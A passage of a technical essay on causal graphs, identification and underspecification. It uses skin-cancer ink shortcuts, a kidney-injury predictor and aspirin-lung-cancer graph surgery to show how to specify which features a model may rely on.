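# Using causal models to specify which features a learned model may rely on

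## Causal graphs, identification and what it means to rely on a feature

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how data is generated. Each variable has one equation, which expresses it as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Social scientists and econometricians have long used these models to study cause and effect. Machine-learning researchers now also use them to state exactly which features of its input a trained model may rely on. A feature here is any property of the input that the output can depend on, whether it has its own column in a table or is encoded in the pixels of a photograph.

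We need to specify which features a model may rely on because a model trained only to predict well will use any feature that improves its predictions. Skin cancer classification is a standard example. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen, and the ink shows up in the photograph. A classifier trained on such photographs can base its predictions on the ink instead of the mole.

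In a hypothetical clinic, 200 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, and doctors mark 90% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the benign ones.

| Invented counts | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A marked lesion is malignant 69% of the time (180 of 260) and an unmarked one 2.7% of the time (20 of 740). A model that uses only the marks, calling every marked lesion malignant and every other lesion benign, is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. At a clinic where nobody draws marks, the same model calls everything benign and misses all 200 cancers. Its accuracy there is still 80%, so the failure might go unnoticed.

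*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) showed that ink can mislead a real classifier. Researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without violet ink and ran the images through a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Of the 107 benign moles, the network wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it. Cropping out the ink reduced the false alarms to 3. That is fewer than the 17 without ink, so cropping presumably also removed something else that misled the network, which means cropping is not a clean test of the ink alone. Comparing the same lesion with and without ink comes much closer to a clean test. It shows reliance in the strict sense, in which a model relies on a feature if changing that feature, while holding fixed everything it does not influence, changes the model's output.

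### The equations behind the photographs

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, drew up the causal structure of this case. A slightly simplified version needs five equations:

- malignancy := f₁(noise₁)
- look of the lesion := f₂(malignancy, noise₂)
- marking habit of the clinic := f₃(noise₃)
- ink := f₄(look, marking habit, noise₄)
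- photograph := f₅(look, ink, noise₅)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Each equation, together with its noise, is a mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from every cause to its direct effects, so here it contains malignancy → look → ink → photograph, with further arrows from look to photograph and from marking habit to ink. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) defines the noise terms as independent of one another. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim) also allows two equations to share a noise term, and draws a two-headed arrow between the affected variables to represent an unrecorded common cause.

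The arrows hold information that a table of frequencies lacks. Bayes' rule turns the probability of ink given malignancy into the probability of malignancy given ink, so a purely probabilistic model works just as well with the arrow reversed, as Cho (2024) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*. The direction starts to matter with an intervention, written do(A), which sets the variable A by hand, replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone.

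Suppose a nurse washes the ink off every lesion before the photograph. Washing doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so 20% of the washed lesions are still malignant. Among the lesions that doctors chose to leave unmarked, 2.7% are malignant. In symbols, P(malignant | do(no ink)) = 0.20 while P(malignant | no ink) = 0.027, and a model that fits the clinic's records has learned the second probability.

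A counterfactual concerns one case, such as whether the classifier would still have called this inked lesion malignant had the ink been absent. To answer this with a structural causal model, we first infer the lesion's noise terms from what was observed, then intervene to remove the ink, and then recompute everything downstream with the same noise.

### Reading associations off the graph

A graph implies that certain variables are independent, and three small patterns account for all of it.

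In the chain malignancy → look → ink, malignancy and ink are correlated. But among lesions that look exactly alike, ink carries no further information about malignancy, because the doctor decided which lesions to mark from their look alone. A classifier can still benefit from using ink, even though the photograph also shows the look, because it extracts information from the look imperfectly. Ink is large, violet and easy to detect, and it reflects a trained doctor's judgement. Peters and colleagues note more generally that variables which are redundant in theory can still improve prediction when the learning method is a poor match for the true relationship.

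A common cause also creates an association between its effects. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, notes that clinicians place small adhesive rulers beside lesions that worry them. Ink and rulers therefore tend to appear together, even if neither influences the other. Holding fixed whatever prompted both removes the association.

The pattern reverses with a common effect. Conditioning on one, which means looking only at cases where it took a certain value, can create an association between two things that were independent. Ink is a common effect of the lesion's appearance and the clinic's marking habit. A second invented clinic also sees 20% malignant lesions but inks every lesion. Across all patients, knowing the clinic doesn't help predict malignancy. Among inked lesions, however, 69% are malignant at the first clinic and 20% at the second, because inking depends on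 the lesion's appearance only at the first.

The general rule is called d-separation. Holding fixed a common cause or the middle variable of a chain blocks the path through it. A common effect blocks the path through it unless it, or something downstream of it, is held fixed. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables held fixed.

Three familiar troubles with data have a place in this picture.

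Confounding is an association that comes from a common cause. Suppose a cancer centre marks every lesion with ink and receives the hard cases, while a village practice marks none and sees mostly harmless moles. Ink then predicts cancer in the pooled data, even if a lesion's appearance never affects whether it is marked. Butler and colleagues' graph allows for this, since referral and biopsy practices can link the clinic to the diagnosis.

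Selection creates an association between two variables because entry into the dataset depends on both. If the two clinics that each see 20% malignant lesions archived only inked ones, the archive would show a link between clinic and cancer that does not exist among patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a similar problem in practice. Doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels misrepresents skin lesions at large.

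Overlap is the condition that every relevant combination of values occurs in the data. The invented clinic meets it, though with only 20 unmarked cancers. If the doctors had inked every cancer and nothing else, no photograph would show an inked harmless mole or an unmarked cancer, and a learner could not tell from any amount of such data whether to rely on the ink or the lesion.

### Identification

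A causal quantity is identified if the assumptions and the distribution of the observed data allow it only one value. Yang and Bareinboim describe a procedure that takes a question, the data and a set of assumptions, usually expressed as a graph, and determines whether the data and assumptions are enough to compute an answer. If they are not, a larger sample of the same data does not help. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data alone leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. Good accuracy on held-out data likewise does not determine which features a model uses.

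Peters and colleagues work through a real case in which the graph rescues the answer. Of 700 patients with kidney stones, half had open surgery and 78% of those recovered; the other half had a procedure through a small puncture and 83% recovered. Yet open surgery did better on small stones (93% against 87%) and also on large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given it to most of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, so stone size was a common cause of treatment and recovery. If it was the only one, the recovery rate under an intervention is identified:

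P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, size) × P(size), summed over the two sizes.

This gives 83.2% for open surgery and 78.2% for the puncture, which reverses the raw comparison. The calculation assumes there is no other common cause; if there is an unrecorded one, the formula still returns a number, but there is no reason to interpret it as the effect of treatment.

Randomizing the ink does not identify the share of lesions whose verdict would have been different with the ink reversed. Suppose a coin flip decides which lesions get ink, an archive keeps one photograph of each lesion with the classifier's verdict, and the classifier flags half of the inked lesions and half of the others. The share could be zero, if half the lesions are flagged with or without ink and the other half never are. It could also be 100%, if half are flagged only with ink and the other half only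 without it. Both possibilities produce the same archive. Peters and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that two models can make the same predictions about every intervention but different predictions about counterfactuals.

Researchers can test whether the classifier relies on the ink by photographing each lesion with and without it, as the 2019 study did, or by editing the ink out of a photograph and running the classifier again. Nobody can treat the same kidney stone twice from the same starting point, so in this respect questions about a model are easier to answer than questions about patients, provided someone can produce a believable photograph of the same lesion without the ink.

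### Predicting causes from effects

A classifier that predicts malignancy from a photograph of a lesion is doing anti-causal prediction, because it infers a cause, the malignancy, from its effect on how the lesion looks. Causal prediction instead goes from causes to an effect. If the label were the verdict of a dermatologist who had looked at the same photographs, the task would be causal, because the photographs would have helped cause the label.

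Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The edit could change a label based on a doctor's visual impression, but not one based on a laboratory result. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the scan, and the image alone doesn't show whether this happened.

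The causal direction matters when conditions change. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) treats the probability of the effect given the cause as the mechanism and assumes that it is independent of how common the cause is. Suppose cancer becomes half as common at the invented clinic while the doctors keep their habits. Of 1,000 lesions, 100 are now malignant, and the doctors ink 90 of those and 90 of the 900 benign ones. The chance of ink given cancer is still 90%, but the chance of cancer given ink has dropped from 69% to 50%. Anyone who knows the new cancer rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule. If instead the doctors change how they mark lesions, the mechanism has changed, and knowing the cancer rate does not help.

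A skin cancer classifier should examine the look of the lesion, which is an effect of the disease. A rule that models should use only the causes of what they predict would therefore be absurd in this case.

### Three meanings of "may not use"

A hospital that forbids its classifier to use ink could have any of these requirements in mind:

1. Ink is not among the inputs. The builders delete the column, or paint over the violet pixels.
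2. The output would not change had the ink been different. For every lesion, the classifier gives the same verdict with ink and without. Researchers call this counterfactual invariance, and some train models for it.
3. The output is statistically independent of ink. The classifier flags the same share of inked lesions as of bare ones.

A classifier can be unaffected by the ink and still fail the independence requirement by a wide margin. Suppose a perfect classifier uses only the lesion and flags exactly the 200 cancers. Drawing or erasing ink never changes its output, yet it flags 69% of the marked lesions and 2.7% of the unmarked ones, because doctors tend to mark cancers.

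Audits can make the same mistake. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, trained a model that handles images and text on synthetic pictures in which one feature was negatively correlated with the label, then audited it on pictures in which that correlation was positive. An audit that only correlated the model's outputs with the features got the direction of the feature's effect right in 18% of the runs. Their own method, which measures how sensitive the output is to the model's internal activity, got it right in 92%. Finding a feature inside a network doesn't prove that the network relies on it either. In the experiments of *ICON decomposition* (2026), probes (small classifiers that test whether a network's activity encodes some property) flagged image artifacts that the network had never learned to use.

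A classifier's output can be independent of ink even though the classifier relies on ink. At the invented clinic, even a classifier that knew every diagnosis would have to make at least 173 mistakes to achieve this independence. It could flag all 20 unmarked cancers, which are 2.7% of the unmarked lesions, but then only about 7 of the 180 marked cancers, because it must flag the same share of marked and unmarked lesions. To leave the other 173 unflagged, it has to check for ink. If the ink were erased from one of those cancers, the classifier would flag it.

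Requiring that the output would have been the same with different ink comes closest to what "rely" means, but this requirement also needs a stated scope. Janizek and colleagues drew blue and purple dots on generated pictures of skin and gave them to OpenFlamingo, an open model. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but on lighter skin only when it contained none. A test with a single prompt, or on one group of patients, could have missed the reliance.

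Leaving ink out of the inputs is the easiest requirement to check, but it guarantees the least, because the inputs may still include proxies, which are other features that carry the same information. Suppose the clinic keeps its records in a table, and a ruler lies beside 95% of the inked lesions and 5% of the others. The builders delete the ink column and keep the ruler column. A lesion with a ruler is malignant 61% of the time (172 of 284) and one without is malignant 3.9% of the time (28 of 716), so most of the shortcut is still available to the model.

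Whether the model still relies on ink depends on why the rulers are there. If a nurse measures any mole marked with ink, then ink causes rulers. Drawing on a harmless mole leads the nurse to add a ruler, which changes the output, so the model relies on ink even though it never receives ink as an input. If instead a doctor marks and measures a mole because it looks worrying, erasing the ink leaves the ruler in place and the output does not change, so strictly the model does not rely on ink. Both graphs can produce the same 1,000 rows, so telling them apart requires an assumption about the graph or an experiment at the clinic.

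The hospital would hardly be happy with the worried-doctor version, since the model would fail at any clinic that has no rulers. It probably wanted to keep out the doctor's suspicion, and the ink was just the visible part of that. But the suspicion comes from the lesion's appearance, which the classifier has to be free to use. The requirement must therefore allow the path that runs directly from the lesion's appearance to the photograph and forbid the one that runs through the doctor's actions.

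## A kidney-injury predictor whose accuracy does not settle which features it uses

Running the same training procedure twice on the same data can produce two models that score equally well but rely on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for cases where many models fit the held-out data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples uses hospital records.

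Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it by comparing a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, with earlier levels. D'Amour and colleagues used an existing design for a recurrent neural network and trained it to predict the injury up to 48 hours ahead. This kind of network reads a patient's record step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with each record divided into six-hour blocks.

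Such records mix facts about the patient with facts about the hospital. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, as part of a broad routine panel of blood tests. Patients who need closer watching also have it measured at other hours, often with a smaller panel. A creatinine test at two in the morning is therefore a sign that somebody was worried, whatever the result, just as ink around a mole is. The timing could lose its meaning as soon as a hospital reorganizes its ward rounds.

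### Fifteen networks with nearly the same score

The researchers trained 15 networks, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell (the unit that updates the network's memory). The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They scored each network by the area under its precision-recall curve, normalized for how rare the injury is. The curve plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases caught. All 15 scores fell between 34.59 and 36.61, so held-out performance gave little reason to prefer one network over another.

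They then altered the test records in two ways. The first shifted a patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, which changed the time of day of every test but not its result or its place in the sequence. The second did the same and also deleted the blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. They reasoned that a network that used only the patient's physiology should give the same predictions as before.

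The overall scores barely changed, ranging from 34.74 to 36.21 after the shift and from 33.46 to 35.21 after both changes. The gap between the best and worst networks did not widen on this measure, but it did when the researchers scored each time of day separately.

The individual predictions changed much more. Two of the networks used the same type of cell, long short-term memory, and differed only in their seed. Both networks' risk estimates changed when the record moved to another time of day, but one network's changed far more. Some of these changes pushed a patient's estimate across the alarm threshold, and the alarms that flipped were mostly for different patients and moments in different networks. A hospital could have installed one network instead of the other without knowing that they differed in this way.

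The altered records are artificial, and few hospitals run a full morning panel at midnight. Networks that make different predictions for such a record might therefore make the same predictions for every patient they are used on. But a hospital that moved its rounds to the evening would produce records like these, and the original scores don't show which networks would still predict accurately there.

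### When a requirement costs accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best predictor on the training data must use the unwanted feature. A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients has such a conflict.

| Invented counts | Kidney injury | No injury |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine rising, night test | 60 | 20 |
| Creatinine rising, no night test | 10 | 40 |
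| Creatinine steady, night test | 20 | 10 |
| Creatinine steady, no night test | 10 | 830 |

The most accurate rule flags everyone who had a night test and makes 50 mistakes. The best rule that uses only creatinine flags everyone whose level is rising and makes 90. Night tests carry information that the creatinine trend lacks, perhaps because a nurse noticed that the patient looked ill. If the hospital forbids the model to use night tests, the model will make 40 more mistakes on the hospital's own patients, and training with a different seed or a larger sample will not remove them.

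At a second ward, doctors order a night test for every patient with rising creatinine and for nobody else, so a rule based on night tests makes exactly the same mistakes as a rule based on creatinine. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that reach the same prediction from different features. The two rules would disagree only about patients who have either rising creatinine or a night test but not both, and the ward has no such patients. This is why D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a lack of positivity (also called overlap), meaning that the data lack the combinations of values that would separate the models.

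At the second ward, a model that doesn't use night tests can be just as accurate, so forbidding them only decides between equally accurate models. At the first ward, forbidding them reduces accuracy now in return for a model that should stay accurate if the hospital's habits change. The hospital would want to know how much accuracy it would lose before agreeing to this.

Real records usually lie in between, with a few patients in the informative groups, but perhaps too few to choose a model by. If the skin clinic with 20 unmarked cancers held out a fifth of its lesions for validation, it would expect about four of those cancers among them, and a single lucky guess would change a model's score on that group by 25 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared several methods for correcting image classifiers under such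 conditions and found that the scarcity of these cases made model selection and tuning unreliable.

The 15 similar scores point to underspecification as the kidney predictor's problem, since the networks relied on timing to different degrees but performed about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues also trained a network without the timestamp, which scored 36.8, against 34.6 to 36.6 for the others, so removing the timestamp did not lower performance.

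That result is encouraging, but it shows only that a network can work without the timestamp itself. Even without the timestamp, the researchers could recover the time of day with 85% accuracy, presumably because the pattern of tests indicates it. The experiment leaves open whether a network could work without any information about timing, and such a network might well score lower.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a built-in constraint can reduce performance only slightly. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models that pass much of their computation through a layer of human-readable concepts. This reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed across three orders of magnitude of computing power. However, the team was testing its own design. The design also makes features visible without forbidding any,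 so we can infer little from it about how much banning a useful feature would reduce performance.

### What counts as operational

In the kidney experiment, D'Amour and colleagues treat the time of day and the choice of tests as operational, meaning that they reflect how the hospital works. They concede in a footnote that neither is purely operational, because kidney function varies over the day and the other tests in a panel carry information about the patient's physiology.

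This complicates both interventions. Moving a blood sample from morning to midnight while keeping its creatinine level fixed ignores any effect the hour itself has on the kidneys. Deleting the potassium result removes both a clue about the doctor's concern and the patient's potassium level. If a network performs worse without the result, it may have been relying on the doctor's habits, the patient's chemistry or both.

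The requirement "Do not use operational features" is therefore too vague to implement. The hospital might want the model to use the potassium level but ignore the fact that somebody ordered the test. A record contains a potassium level only if somebody ordered the test, so deleting columns cannot remove the information about the order while keeping the level.

### The same ambiguity in other models

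The kidney predictor was one of several cases. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes the others. One involved networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The performance of networks that differed only in their random seed varied more on images from a new type of camera than their standard scores suggested. In language tasks, the seed affected how heavily a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

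Changing the seed may still understate the problem, because networks trained in the same way can learn to use the same easy features. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models together and penalized them for responding to the same small changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues.

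They also tried to define how underspecified a task is. Roughly, they take the largest set of models that all fit the training and validation data well, and in which any two disagree on almost every case from outside the training distribution. The degree of underspecification is that set's volume as a share of all the models considered. Taken literally, the definition fails for the yes-or-no labels it was written for, because at least two of any three models must give the same answer to each case, so three models can't all disagree with one another almost everywhere. Teney and colleagues also suggest counting how many dissimilar models one can train, which is a more usable measure.

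In their example, if birds always appear against natural backgrounds, a classifier can use either shape or background to identify them. The data don't determine which it should use, so somebody has to specify shape. For traffic signs, it could be right to give colour priority over shape, so no general preference for one sort of feature would work in both cases.

Recent experiments have found the same dependence on the seed in language models. The clearest evidence comes from small models, because researchers can train many copies of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained 80 copies of each of several small models to turn statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that has barked is asleep" becomes "is the dog that has barked asleep?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces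 "has the dog that barked is asleep?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most of the six-layer copies followed it on every test sentence where the two rules gave different results, but some followed the crude rule on all of them. The split remained when the share was raised to 100%.

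The training data still affect which features a model uses. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that results were inconsistent across random seeds when the training sentences were of intermediate diversity and complexity. A builder who can choose the training data may therefore be able to control this without adding a constraint.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models on a task with strings of brackets that could be solved either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings where the two rules disagree, most models fell into two groups, one for each rule. The number of layers and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) had the most effect on which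 group a model fell into, but the random seed also had some effect.

On the new strings, a few of the one-layer models relied on the first bracket alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, an audit on a hospital's own records could find no reliance on a feature that would drive the model's output elsewhere.

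The evidence is weaker for larger models. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three reinforcement-learning runs that rewarded accuracy and differed only in their seed. The measured dependence of the model's actions on its written reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign changed between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, which omitted the requested answer line in 3% to 41% of responses, depending on the run. Accuracy also varied between those runs, so they are weaker evidence of underspecification than the kidney networks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a model with about a billion parameters gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. These results show that important behaviour can depend on chance in training,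 but they do not identify which input features are responsible.

### Causal graphs as a way to state requirements

D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements builders have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. To close this gap, someone who knows the application has to express the missing requirements in a form that can constrain a model. D'Amour and colleagues proposed using causal graphs for this. A clinician who doesn't know how to write a training objective can still say that staffing affects when a blood test happens but has no effect on the patient's kidneys.

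They did not expect such requirements to reduce accuracy on the training distribution, since an underspecified procedure can already return models that satisfy them. This holds for the second invented ward but not for the first, where the same requirement adds 40 mistakes. Drawing the graph doesn't prevent them, and the graph has to be drawn with some care. For the kidney records, time of day would need one arrow to kidney function and another to the ordering of tests, and the requirement would have to block the route through test ordering but not the one through kidney function.

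## A cancer-diagnosis model that must not depend on prescribing habits

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) presents a method for blocking one route from a feature to the output while keeping another open. In its four-variable example, a model has to estimate whether a patient has lung cancer (T) from whether the patient has chest pain (C) and whether the patient takes aspirin (A). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K), which the data don't include, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the risk of heart disease.

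Data on aspirin use helps the model in two ways. Aspirin dulls pain, so the model needs this data to interpret a report of pain. Taking aspirin is also a sign that the patient smokes. The effect on pain should be the same in every hospital, but the link with smoking depends on how the local doctors prescribe. A model for use in many hospitals should therefore use the effect on pain but not the link with smoking.

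An invented example shows what happens when the model does depend on prescribing habits. Half of all patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with lung cancer have chest pain, compared with 5% of those without it. A northern hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. A southern hospital gives it to 10% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers.

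| Invented counts, per 100,000 patients | Northern hospital | Southern hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Take aspirin | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Take aspirin, have lung cancer | 9,100 | 1,900 |
| Take aspirin, have pain and lung cancer | 3,640 | 760 |
| Take aspirin, have pain but no lung cancer | 2,045 | 2,405 |
| Share with lung cancer among those in pain on aspirin | 64% | 24% |

An ordinary model trained in the north estimates a 64% chance of lung cancer for a patient who has pain and takes aspirin. In the south the correct figure is 24%, although the disease, the drug and the patients are the same.

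### Marking what may change

A selection diagram, introduced by Pearl and Bareinboim in 2011, is a causal graph with extra square nodes that mark which mechanisms may differ between environments. An arrow from a square node S to a variable means that the mechanism producing that variable may change in any way between environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues call such a variable mutable. The aspirin diagram has the arrows K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C, plus S → A, because only prescribing may vary.

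The arrows missing from S matter at least as much. Because no arrow runs from S to smoking, cancer or pain, the diagram implies that every hospital sees the same share of smokers, and that smoking is equally dangerous and aspirin relieves pain equally well everywhere. A hospital in a town where smoking is twice as common would violate the first assumption.

A predictor is stable if it does not depend on any square node. With enough data, fitting a stable predictor at the northern hospital would give the same rule as fitting it at the southern one.

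The obvious way to get a stable predictor is to drop features until the remaining ones are safe, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call graph pruning. Two paths lead from S to cancer here: S → A ← K → T and S → A → C ← T. Aspirin is a common effect on the first path, and pain is a common effect on the other, so both paths are blocked as long as the model uses neither feature. There are three ways to use them:

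- With aspirin alone, the model holds a common effect fixed and opens the path through smoking. In the invented data, 18.2% of aspirin-takers have lung cancer in the north and 3.8% in the south.
- With pain alone, both paths open, because pain is a common effect itself and also lies downstream of aspirin. Deleting the aspirin column therefore leaves a model that still depends on prescribing habits.
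- With both features, the path through smoking is open again.

Only the empty set of features is stable. A model without features predicts the overall rate of 11% for every patient, which is useless for diagnosis.

### Removing the prescribing step

The alternative is to keep both features and remove the prescribing mechanism from the calculation. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this graph surgery. According to the diagram, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per mechanism:

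P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K) differs between hospitals. An intervention do(A) deletes exactly this factor, and summing over the unrecorded smoking status then turns P(K) × P(T | K) into P(T):

P(T, C | do(A)) = P(T) × P(C | T, A)

The predictor P(T | C, do(A)) is the product P(T) × P(C | T, A) divided by the sum of that product over both values of T. Using it doesn't require changing a patient's medication, because the model takes the patient's actual aspirin status and treats it as if it had been set by an intervention. Both factors can be estimated from records that don't include smoking status, provided that cancer and aspirin use meet the overlap condition.

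For the patient who has pain and takes aspirin, the two products are 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.044 for cancer and 0.89 × 0.05 = 0.0445 for no cancer. The stable predictor gives 0.50 at both hospitals.

However, this score is not calibrated at either hospital. If it were, half of the patients who score 50% would have the disease, but the share is 64% in the north and 24% in the south. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) explain why in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*. They prove that a predictor of this kind equals the ordinary predictor in a hypothetical environment where the mutable variable is assigned uniformly at random, regardless of its usual causes. A score of 50% would therefore be correct at a hospital that gave each patient aspirin with probability one half.

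Whether this is a good compromise depends on where the model will be used. For patients in pain on aspirin, the stable score adds 0.02 to the lowest achievable mean squared error in the north and 0.07 in the south. The ordinary model trained in the north adds nothing in the north and 0.16 in the south. A doctor who reads the stable score of 50% as a literal probability will be misled at both hospitals.

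The hospitals could have avoided the problem by recording whether patients smoke. A model that uses smoking, aspirin and pain is stable, because holding smoking fixed blocks the path through it. For patients who take aspirin and have pain, the model gives smokers a 67% chance of cancer and non-smokers 14%, and these figures are correct at both hospitals. Builders who can still collect data should ask patients whether they smoke before resorting to graph surgery.

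The method also applies when the disease rate varies, so that S points to T. No subset of features is stable then, not even the empty one. Graph surgery deletes the factor P(T) as well and predicts from P(C | T, A) alone, which treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand. The same patient now scores 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89. This score is stable across hospitals but far from the patient's real risk at either of them.

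### The search for a stable predictor

With more variables, finding the right formula by hand is hard. Subbaswamy and colleagues automate the search as follows:

1. Replace each unrecorded common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. Smoking disappears and T ↔ A takes its place.
2. List the mutable variables that were recorded, here only aspirin. Every candidate predictor will intervene on all of them.
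3. Go through every subset of the remaining features. Here there are two, the empty set and chest pain.
4. For each subset, rewrite the conditional question as a joint one. P(T | C, do(A)) follows from P(T, C | do(A)) by normalizing.
5. Ask the ID algorithm whether the data and the graph identify the joint distribution, and if so, by what formula.
6. Repeat this with an intervention on the target as well, which uses only the target's effects. Deleting more arrows can make an unidentified quantity identified.
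7. Fit every formula found, compare the resulting predictors on held-out data from the training environments and return the one with the lowest loss. If no formula was found, report failure.

The ID algorithm in step 5 goes back to Tian and Pearl (2002). It sorts the variables into groups connected by two-headed arrows, here {T, A} and {C}, and tries to isolate the mechanisms needed to answer the question by removing the other variables one at a time. It can remove a variable if none of its remaining direct effects are in the same group. To isolate the mechanism for pain, it removes cancer and then aspirin, which it can do because their only direct effect, pain, is in the other group. The result is P(C | T, A). Isolating the mechanism for cancer gives P(T), and the product of the two is the formula derived above.

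A single extra arrow can prevent this. Smoking causes heart disease, which can cause chest pain, so a cardiologist might insist on an arrow from smoking to pain. All three recorded variables would then share a hidden cause and form a single group. Because aspirin would be in the same group as pain, which it affects, the algorithm could no longer separate aspirin's effect on pain from smoking's. The only predictor left would be the overall rate of 11%. Researchers can sometimes still bound a quantity that is not identified. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies selection diagrams to the related problem of assessing a given classifier's loss in an unseen environment.

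### What the proofs guarantee

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the search is sound and complete. Every predictor it returns is stable, and if it fails, no predictor based on an interventional distribution is both stable and identified. Graph surgery can find every stable predictor that pruning can, and it succeeds in some cases where pruning finds only the empty set. These results all assume that the diagram is right.

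A stable predictor can still be inaccurate, so they also ask when graph surgery is worst-case optimal, meaning that the predictor's largest expected squared error over all environments the diagram allows is as small as possible. They prove this for the predictor that uses all the non-mutable features, provided that it is identified and either its formula reduces to an ordinary conditional probability given some subset of the features or its value does not depend on the mutable variables.

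A drug that affects recovery only through its concentration in the blood would meet the condition about mutable variables. Suppose that doctors choose who gets the drug partly on grounds that nobody recorded and that also affect recovery, and that these choices vary between hospitals. No subset of features is stable here. Graph surgery predicts recovery from the concentration by averaging over the drug:

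Σ P(recovery | drug, concentration) × P(drug), summed over the values of drug

The result depends only on the concentration. But the aspirin predictor generally meets neither condition, because the pain can't be interpreted without the aspirin status. So the theorems don't establish worst-case optimality for the paper's leading example.

In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) considered a graph in which the disease directly influences the mutable variable and both influence a symptom. They found that a model that uses the symptom can perform worse in the worst case than one that ignores it.

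Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients. A certain drug makes everyone with the disease cough, along with a quarter of healthy patients. Without the drug, coughing is equally common in both groups. The stable predictor gives a patient on the drug a 50% chance of disease if they cough and 0% if they don't, and gives everyone else 20%. At a hospital that gives the drug to every healthy patient and no sick ones, its mean squared error is 0.178, which is worse than the 0.160 that predicting 20% for everyone gives at every hospital.

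This also casts doubt on the last step of the search, which chooses the candidate with the lowest loss on data from the training environments. That candidate may do badly in other environments. Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof that graph surgery is optimal among stable predictors relies on this choice.

Liu and colleagues tested this on patients from an Alzheimer's study. They predicted a score of everyday functioning from brain scans, genetic data and sex. They treated seven age groups as environments and trained on four at a time. When they chose the features by validation loss, as graph surgery does, the largest mean squared error in the remaining groups was 1.069. Choosing them by an estimate of the worst-case error reduced it to 0.890.

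Even with the weaker choice, graph surgery did better than ordinary prediction (1.399) and the seven other published methods tested. This is encouraging evidence from a different team, though the smallest age group had only 27 patients and the experiment used three random splits. Liu and colleagues also had to learn the graph from the data. Trying all subsets of the 25 stable variables would have taken an estimated 6.4 years of computing, so they grouped subsets that must have the same worst-case error and finished in 42 hours.

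### Simulations and bicycle rentals

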